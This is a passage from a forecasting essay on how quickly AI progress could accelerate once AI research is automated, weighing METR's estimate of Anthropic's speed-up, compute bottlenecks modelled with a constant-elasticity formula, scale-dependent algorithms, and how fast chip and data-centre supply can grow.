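Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurable ones that a model can't cheat, and collecting the data to train for them. Patel replied that developers already have some good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A more ambitious test would be to see whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

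On data, he described a study he had commissioned with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton University, which compared training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AI could presumably take it over. However, the study covers public datasets for pretraining, and a model learning surgery or management may need data that filtering cannot supply.

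### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic's progress may have sped up for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's acceleration with an earlier one at OpenAI. Frontier progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's models accounted for that acceleration, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and was about the same size.

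Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), obtained later. He argues that if AI research had doubled in speed twice, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, which it is not.

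This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. On nostalgebraist's account, the other companies' baseline already included OpenAI's acceleration, so the later increase looked smaller.

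His explanation is compatible with METR's view that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. They disagree about what is keeping progress fast now, and Anthropic has redacted evidence that would help outsiders choose between the two views. More data should eventually help, because Anthropic's progress would follow a steady new line after a one-off gain but should keep getting steeper if AI is giving more and more help. If agents are the cause, OpenAI should also show a second acceleration, since its researchers use them heavily too. Patel reports that the top tenth of users among those researchers went from about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

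The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fitted well with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a class of larger Anthropic models, if progress also became about 1.6 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump with no lasting change in speed, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

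dprkay, who also writes under a pseudonym, lists further complications. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor, another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted, and the error bars are large enough for some of the pattern to be noise. Despite all this, dprkay's best guess is that progress is now about twice as fast, but that for much of 2026 the speed-up was nearer 1.5-fold. If so, the acceleration is more recent than METR's average suggests, and progress is still gathering speed.

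### From today's speed to the length of the gap

METR's result is much more useful for estimating when the gap might start than how long it will last. Most of the AI Futures Project's new methods only extend a trend to SAR. To forecast anything later, Lifland and colleagues had to rely on models of how automation feeds back into progress. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only explosion happens. The 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to TED-AI before 2028 therefore depends heavily on assumptions about a feedback loop that METR did not measure.

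The result makes a slow start to the gap less likely. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, it doubled about every seven and a half months. Software progress 2.4 times as fast would double it about every three months. If full automation added nothing to this starting pace and the stock of chips stopped growing, ten further doublings would take about a year with r at 1.5, two and a half years with r at 1, and more than 13 years with r at 0.7. A faster start would shorten all of these times, and there is good reason to expect one, since people now do much of the research. But r is still so uncertain that the gap could be one year or ten, even if a doubling in the pace of progress were confirmed.

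The size of the speed-up is only a rough guide to how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about a tenfold rise in research effort over 16 ECI points. Cotra estimates a tenfold increase in labour, but for staff who use newer internal models, so her estimate covers more than 16 points. And if experiments matter as much as labour, ten times the labour raises total research effort only about threefold. The loop looks much stronger than Naam supposed, but it may still be too weak to sustain its own acceleration while people do part of the work.

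A gap of several decades is harder to reconcile with these findings. Twenty years at the pace METR measured would bring as much progress as forty years at the pace of 2024 and 2025. For the gap to last that long, superintelligence would have to be extremely far beyond automated research, or progress would have to slow drastically after AI took over the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a shortage that doesn't affect today's researchers could hold back a workforce hundreds of times larger, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

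## Whether experiment compute limits automated researchers

Today's AI researchers have far more chips each than an automated workforce would. If OpenAI had used half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for experiments, a few thousand human researchers would have had a few hundred chips each. Ten million simulated researchers running on the other half would each have had about two hours a day on a single H100 for their experiments.

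Researchers need chips because they can rarely work out on paper whether a change to a model will help. Instead, they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Small tests can mislead them. In a 2026 review of software progress for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and found that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small tests can also hide good ideas. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it transformed much larger models.

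Sceptics of a short gap accept that a huge automated workforce would waste less compute than human researchers do. But they think it would eventually be running the best experiments its chips allowed, and that more thinking would then add little. Each advance would also take more experiments than the last, because new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow until the company got more chips.

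### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight α reflects how much of the work depends on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas model that Cotra used, in which adding labour can raise the pace without limit. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and adding labour without more compute can raise the pace only up to a limit.

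To find the ceiling, hold compute at today's level (K = 1), give both inputs equal weight (α = ½) and let labour grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, that is 2^5, so progress can never go more than 32 times as fast as today. Smaller increases in labour give these results:

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
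|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses these ceilings while responding to the economists' objection. Epoch researchers had made the objection using an elasticity of 0.7, which other economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling just under six. Davidson had heard that estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

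### From a speed limit to a length of time

How long the gap lasts under a given ceiling depends on whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. But if only tests close in size to the largest training runs are useful, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests however good the software becomes.

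The table shows how long ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency would take in each case. It assumes unlimited labour, a fixed stock of chips and efficiency that was tripling every year beforehand. As before, r measures the returns to research effort.

| Ceiling on the pace | Experiments get cheaper in step with software, r = 1 | Experiments get no cheaper, r = 1.5 | Experiments get no cheaper, r = 1 |
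|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times today's | 10 weeks | 4 years | 29 years |
| 4 times | 19 months | 34 years | Over 200 years |
| 2 times | 3 years | 69 years | Over 400 years |

If experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, research effort reaches its maximum and stays there while ideas keep getting harder to find. With a ceiling of 32 and an r of 1, efficiency would double five times in the first eleven months, but the tenth doubling alone would take nearly 15 years. If experiments come to need less compute, the formula's two inputs, compute and labour, grow together. Doubling both doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ, so research effort keeps up with the difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1, even if labour were a very poor substitute for compute.

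Companies will keep buying chips, so the figures in centuries are not forecasts. They imply that after an initial burst, software would improve only about as fast as the growing supply of chips allowed. The same limit is compatible with a gap of weeks or of decades, so its exact value matters less than whether better software lets researchers run more of the experiments they need.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

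In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies instead of using an estimate from factories. They assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of compute and researchers that will get its research done. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should use more compute per researcher, and they infer the elasticity from the size of that increase. If wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher also doubles, the elasticity is 1. If compute per researcher more than doubles, the elasticity is higher, which means the company can replace researchers with compute fairly easily.

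The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. The analysis assumes that AI did none of the research in that period.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline version measures the compute input as the amount of computing power used for research. It gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that fixed compute puts no ceiling on progress. Their alternative version uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

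The results conflict because they depend on how compute is priced. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if compute and labor were easy to substitute for each other. But training runs grew so fast that an experiment close to the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it with labor.

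Ordinary statistical error doesn't explain the disagreement. Two standard errors above the alternative estimate, counting Whitfill and Wu's allowance for bad data, the elasticity is only about 0.7 and the ceiling about seven. Two standard errors below the baseline estimate, the elasticity is still above 1. The answer therefore depends on which version describes AI research correctly. Whitfill and Wu say the baseline has better data, but they also note that if it were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result.

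They acknowledge that their data are weak. Their headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, they filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. The research compute data are the weakest. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is the most important input to the estimate that most favours a long gap.

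Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their estimates. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for a software-only intelligence explosion. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2, because labour accounts for only half of the research input. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, is just below that. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. All three conditions depend on the assumption that better software doesn't increase the number of useful experiments.

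### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are a good guide to a workforce of millions of AI systems. Economists typically made these estimates from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Automated research could change it by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of exactly 6 or 32, though it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

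Davidson finds more support in estimates over longer periods, which tend to give a higher elasticity. Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden increase in workers soon leads to a shortage of equipment, but that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks, while human firms would take years. In principle, they could replace an experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. Davidson accepts that this isn't practical, because the reasoning would use far more computing power than the experiment.

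He also objects that the economists' data record only the number of workers, whereas automated researchers would also become faster and more intelligent. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as its best member rather than average. If that is right, better researchers alone would raise the pace to the limit implied by the manufacturing estimate. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Whitfill and Wu's results can't contradict them because their analysis treats all labour as identical.

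After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Davidson also found it hard to believe in a ceiling below 10, and somewhat hard to believe in one below 30. Researchers could use abundant labour to make every part of the software more efficient and to learn more from small tests, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. They also need only one route to better models that uses little compute, perhaps better tools or better training data.

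He concludes in the Forethought note that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that in this range, compute would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold, so an explosion could get well under way before any bottleneck slowed it. But by the same formula, with a thousand times today's labour, progress is already only a third as fast if ρ is −0.2 as it is if ρ is 0. Chan and colleagues expect a company to have at least that much labour on the day it automates its research, so a shortage of compute could matter from the beginning of the gap.

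Davidson is also more cautious in his forecast than in his list of objections. In 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would multiply effective training compute (actual compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

His most important argument is that experiments need less compute as software improves. He expected sceptics to reply that only near-frontier experiments count. He pointed out that the world had enough compute for far fewer of these than ten years earlier, because training runs had grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. This is a strong answer if that progress came from new ideas. If much of it came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, steady progress is weak evidence that researchers can manage without large experiments.

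### Whether the best ideas need large runs

An algorithm is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the compute used for training. Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago's XLab looked for such algorithms in the published history of several families of language models, including early GPTs, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Memory was not a problem for those models, so the method brought little benefit, but it became valuable once models grew.

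The team also tested several algorithms on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. For each one, they estimated how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it. Three improvements that work at any model size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. By comparison, the transformer architecture has made large models 10 to 50 times more efficient. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total improvement in efficiency, and concludes that a software explosion would be harder than it seems.

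That percentage depends on very few inventions. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer or derived from it, and the estimates of the large gains came from published work rather than the team's own tests. The team also left out post-training and treated training data as fixed, although both have since become major sources of progress.

Josephson thinks Davidson overlooked how much "small" experiments have grown. Leading laboratories now run tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small only compared with their largest training runs. Tests of this size may be big enough to reveal a scale-dependent advance without a full frontier run. This partly supports Davidson's argument, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep running them. But progress may have continued because the tests kept growing, which a fixed stock of chips would prevent.

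Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Epoch AI's review, they trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of this gain came from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

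If this is right, companies got much of their measured software progress by applying a couple of scale-dependent ideas in larger and larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to find new ideas of similar importance instead. However, Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10^18 operations in any experiment, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so their result for 10^23 operations depends on a trend continuing over five or more orders of magnitude.

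Their results also count against part of Josephson's argument. The transformer was already ahead at about 10^15 operations, which an H100 can perform in one second, and a half-minute experiment would have shown its advantage growing. Small experiments can therefore show that an idea is promising even if its full benefit appears only in large runs. With two hours a day on an H100, each simulated researcher could run a larger experiment than any that Gundlach and colleagues ran. The workforce would still need bigger tests to rule out ideas that look good in small models but fail in larger ones, and those tests would compete for the same chips.

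Many earlier estimates of r assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Ho's own estimate is that it grows tenfold, which would roughly double r if research inputs grew at the same rate as before. But the earlier estimates also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs. After his review, Ho thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

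Ho is also unsure how much software progress depends on scale. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that, and he suspects that better data made much of the difference, as it did in the study that Patel commissioned. Models also continued to improve in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. If an automated workforce could keep improving the data, a shortage of large training runs might matter less.

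Ho leans towards a strong compute bottleneck and Davidson leans against one, but their forecasts are close. Ho gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, and Davidson gives 10–40% to nearly the same event. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, and the gap could also be short with less progress than that.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), published in November, responds to the argument about scale. Davidson agrees that it makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is probably small because of how AI companies measure progress. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The company would report a gain of about 3.3 times. That figure includes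 the benefit of only one year's growth in training compute, not the thousandfold growth between an old invention and its use today. If the company tested its 2026 algorithms with 2025's compute, it might find a gain of 2.5 times.

Davidson warns that all these numbers are invented, but in this example the correction would reduce r by about a quarter. That would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 1.44, still well above 1, and their estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to just under 1. An effect that Davidson would call small could therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

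### What Anthropic has disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how companies could slow AI development together. He argued that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities, since algorithmic progress has dominated their recent growth. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks that as a developer's research becomes more productive, it could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

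Kaplan nevertheless considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, lists the uses he has in mind: experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His colleague Sam McCandlish takes a similar view. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he thinks progress may speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic work, even if training runs hardly grow.

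These statements are consistent, because a company can keep its training runs the same size while using more and more chips for the experiments that determine what goes into them. The finding about training runs is evidence against the strongest form of the argument from scale. If new ideas helped only in much larger runs, Anthropic could hardly have reached the frontier with runs this modest. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed about 200 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or 2,000 runs a tenth of that size. The same chips could complete that many every year as long as the frontier run doesn't grow. But even 2,000 tests a year is very few for 10 million simulated researchers.

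Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 were equally good at predicting text before post-training, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Josephson and Gundlach mostly studied architectures and pretraining, and evidence about those would not reflect this gain.

The claim covers most but not all Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 operations. Pretraining results at Anthropic barely changed from mid-2024 to early 2025, then improved markedly with Mythos Preview. Size may therefore still have mattered for some of the most important gains.

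Kaplan's other claim, that research depends on compute, makes METR's findings harder to interpret. If AI's contribution made software at Anthropic improve about 2.4 times as fast, and experiment compute had stayed fixed, the ceiling on the speed-up could not be two but could be four. With a ρ of −0.5, that 2.4-fold speed-up would take about 12 times as much labour, roughly twice the increase that Cotra's model requires. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, but nobody knows the true figure well enough to choose between the two models.

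Experiment compute probably did not stay fixed either. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but its finding does not cover research compute. Tadepalli calculates that if research compute grew in proportion to the help from AI, AI's own share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

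Tadepalli, whose argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, uses a model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute one of 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.4-fold speed-up in software would take about 4.9 times as much labour. If compute and labour grew together, 2.4 times as much of each would be enough. In that case, the speed-up at Anthropic would be weak evidence of what a much larger workforce could do with the same chips. Anthropic could test the argument by publishing how its research compute has grown.

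### A test with compute held fixed

Davidson asks companies to train their newest algorithms with the previous year's compute and publish the gain in efficiency. The result would do much to settle the dispute, because it would exclude any benefit that comes only from larger training runs. If the gain was nearly as large as the one companies usually calculate, scale dependence would be a minor problem. If most of the gain disappeared, past software progress would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

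That comparison would not reveal how well labour replaces experiments, because the researchers might have had more chips each year to use in finding the algorithms. A company could find out by freezing the experiment budgets of some of its research teams while letting them use as many AI agents as they liked. The increase in labour would have to be large. With ten times the labour, the constant-elasticity formula predicts a speed-up of 2.8 when ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 when it is 0, a difference too small for any company to measure reliably. With a hundred times the labour, it predicts a speed-up of 3.3 when ρ is −0.5, 6 when it is −0.2 and 10 when it is 0. AI agents might provide a hundredfold increase in labour, which hiring people never could.

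The decisive result would be how much faster the teams with frozen compute budgets improved algorithms, as measured by training runs of a fixed size. If a hundredfold increase in labour made them improve algorithms only two or three times as fast, the sceptics would be right that automated research soon has to wait for chips. If it made them about ten times as fast, experiment compute would be a much weaker reason to expect a long gap. The test should run long enough to show whether the gain lasts, since early gains might come from fixing obvious waste.

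Companies are starting to publish some of the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published with the AI Futures Project, proposes that independent auditors verify such reports and that companies face a limit on the share of compute they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If governments or companies adopted the limit, they would also learn how much research slows down with fewer chips.

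## How fast chip supply could grow after research is automated

If automated researchers have to wait for chips, the length of the gap depends on how quickly companies can make more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has lately grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year, which is very fast for a manufactured product. But that growth comes from factories that companies planned years earlier. If a laboratory automated its research tomorrow and ordered ten times as many chips, manufacturers could not make them that year.

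### From a design to a working data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design each chip for a particular manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to start volume production using a new process, A14, in 2028. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers were already submitting A14 designs that July, about two years ahead. He said it takes five to seven years in total to develop such a process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

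Repeating an existing process is quicker. In April 2026, Wei said it takes two to three years to build a fab (a chip factory) and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. He was commenting on Elon Musk's plan to build his own fabs. TSMC itself is sometimes faster. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call, TSMC announced another fab for its established 3-nanometre process in the city of Tainan and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, though TSMC was already expanding in Tainan and may have begun planning the fab earlier.

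Fabs use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced machines come from ASML, a Dutch company. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including the time to install the equipment and learn to make chips with few defects. TSMC doesn't expect its suppliers to delay its current plans, because it works out its needs with them well in advance, but this planning wouldn't help with an unforeseen surge in demand.

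The finished processors then go through advanced packaging, which mounts them next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base. Equipment for CoWoS, TSMC's version of this, takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. CoWoS output is rumoured to reach at least 200,000 wafers a month that year. Supply is so tight that TSMC may raise CoWoS prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found in September that packaging and TSMC's two most advanced processes were still short of capacity.

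Finally, the chips need a building and electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an ordinary data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one up to three, and a large power plant two to three. But xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Nobody has measured how much better AI would shorten these steps, so the last two columns of this table are informed guesses:

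| Step | Time it takes now | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Two years or more before volume production | Most of the design work and simulated testing | Making and testing the first real chips |
| New manufacturing process, with its factory | Five to seven years | Choosing what to try, tracing defects | Running test wafers through real machines |
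| Another fab for a known process | Two to five years | Planning, permit applications, reducing defects after opening | Construction, installing machines |
| Lithography machines | 12–18 months | Design, scheduling, fault-finding | Making precision optics, expanding the supplier's own factories |
| Packaging equipment | At least seven to nine months | Inspection, layout of production lines | Building and qualifying the machines |
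| Memory | Probably years, if it needs a new factory | Design, reducing defects | The same physical steps as any other fab |
| Data centre | One to three years | Design, purchasing, coordinating contractors | Building work, connecting to the grid |
| Power plant | Two to three years | Design, permit applications | Making turbines, construction |

These steps overlap, so the total delay is closer to the length of the longest step than to the sum of them all. For a large, unplanned increase in supply, the longest step is usually building the fab. Chips that arrive in the first year or two after research is automated will therefore come almost entirely from fabs that were already under construction or on order by then. New fabs, however well planned, would add little until the third year.

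That also means supply would keep growing in the meantime. TSMC has close to 25 building projects under way, including 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of schedule. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with the best-known scenario of a short gap, assumed the world's AI computing power would grow about tenfold by December 2027. At a constant growth rate, that implies about 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The actual number was close to that, so the scenario's assumptions about chips have held up well, and they didn't depend on superhuman engineers.

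### Taking chips from other users

A company at the start of the gap can get more chips faster by outbidding other customers for existing ones than by waiting for a new factory. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation because some had not yet been installed. The five AI developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the operating capacity. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

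Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since given separate estimates for the same date:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
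| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they total about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if You's higher figure is right and 51% if the lower one is. "Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain.

OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Suppose two leading laboratories together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. Their share would rise by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 84% after five. About seven months later, they would have all of it. At some point before then, their compute could grow only as fast as factories expanded the world's supply.

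Companies that automated their research in 2027 would therefore have several years when their chip supply could grow faster than the chip industry, while companies that did so in the mid-2030s might have none. This counts against Kokotajlo's suggestion that a later start might speed up the final stretch to superintelligence, because a later start would also leave fewer chips to take from other users.

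A laboratory can also move chips from its customers to its researchers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, so it could have doubled its research compute by shutting ChatGPT down, but it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips. Customers' demand is also rising. A May 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026 (You).

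A company that had a tenth of the world's chips and used half of them for research could in theory increase its research compute twentyfold without any new chips, by moving the rest of its own chips to research and buying or renting everyone else's. It wouldn't get close to that, because rivals would bid against it and governments might object. But a threefold or fourfold increase looks achievable if the company's automated researchers are worth much more than the chips' other uses.

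### What a thousandfold increase would take

Larger increases depend on chip production. If the stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1000 / ln g years. That is 5.0 years if the stock quadruples each year, 6.3 if it triples and 10 if it doubles. It would take about 7.5 years at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found hints that growth is still slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

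The arithmetic doesn't cover who would pay. You expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. He notes that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would make a given amount of computing about 14 times cheaper in ten years. Buying a thousand times as much computing each year would then cost about $72 trillion a year, around two-thirds of current world output. If the increase took only five years, prices would have less time to fall, and the annual cost would be about $270 trillion.

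A thousandfold increase therefore requires either much cheaper chips or a much larger economy. Erdil made this argument when he claimed that rapid progress depends on broad automation. A smaller increase is possible without either. If annual spending rose tenfold over five years, to a little under a tenth of today's world output, and chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, the supply would roughly double each year. That would be a larger share of the economy than most countries spend on their armed forces, but rich countries have spent more in wartime.

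The Epoch essay that estimated lead times in 2025 also predicted that growth would slow well before this point. It argued that investors would want to see returns from each tenfold increase before paying for the next, and that each increase would take about a year longer to build than the last. On current trends, an AI company would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but the essay predicted this would happen around 2035.

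Investors have moved faster than the essay expected. It assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The lead times remain, so the slowdown the essay predicted may still happen, but at a different time.

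### Money, memory and China

Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Anthropic to test whether a laboratory can borrow far more than it earns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Hutcheson could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme: about $35 billion for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for five data centres.

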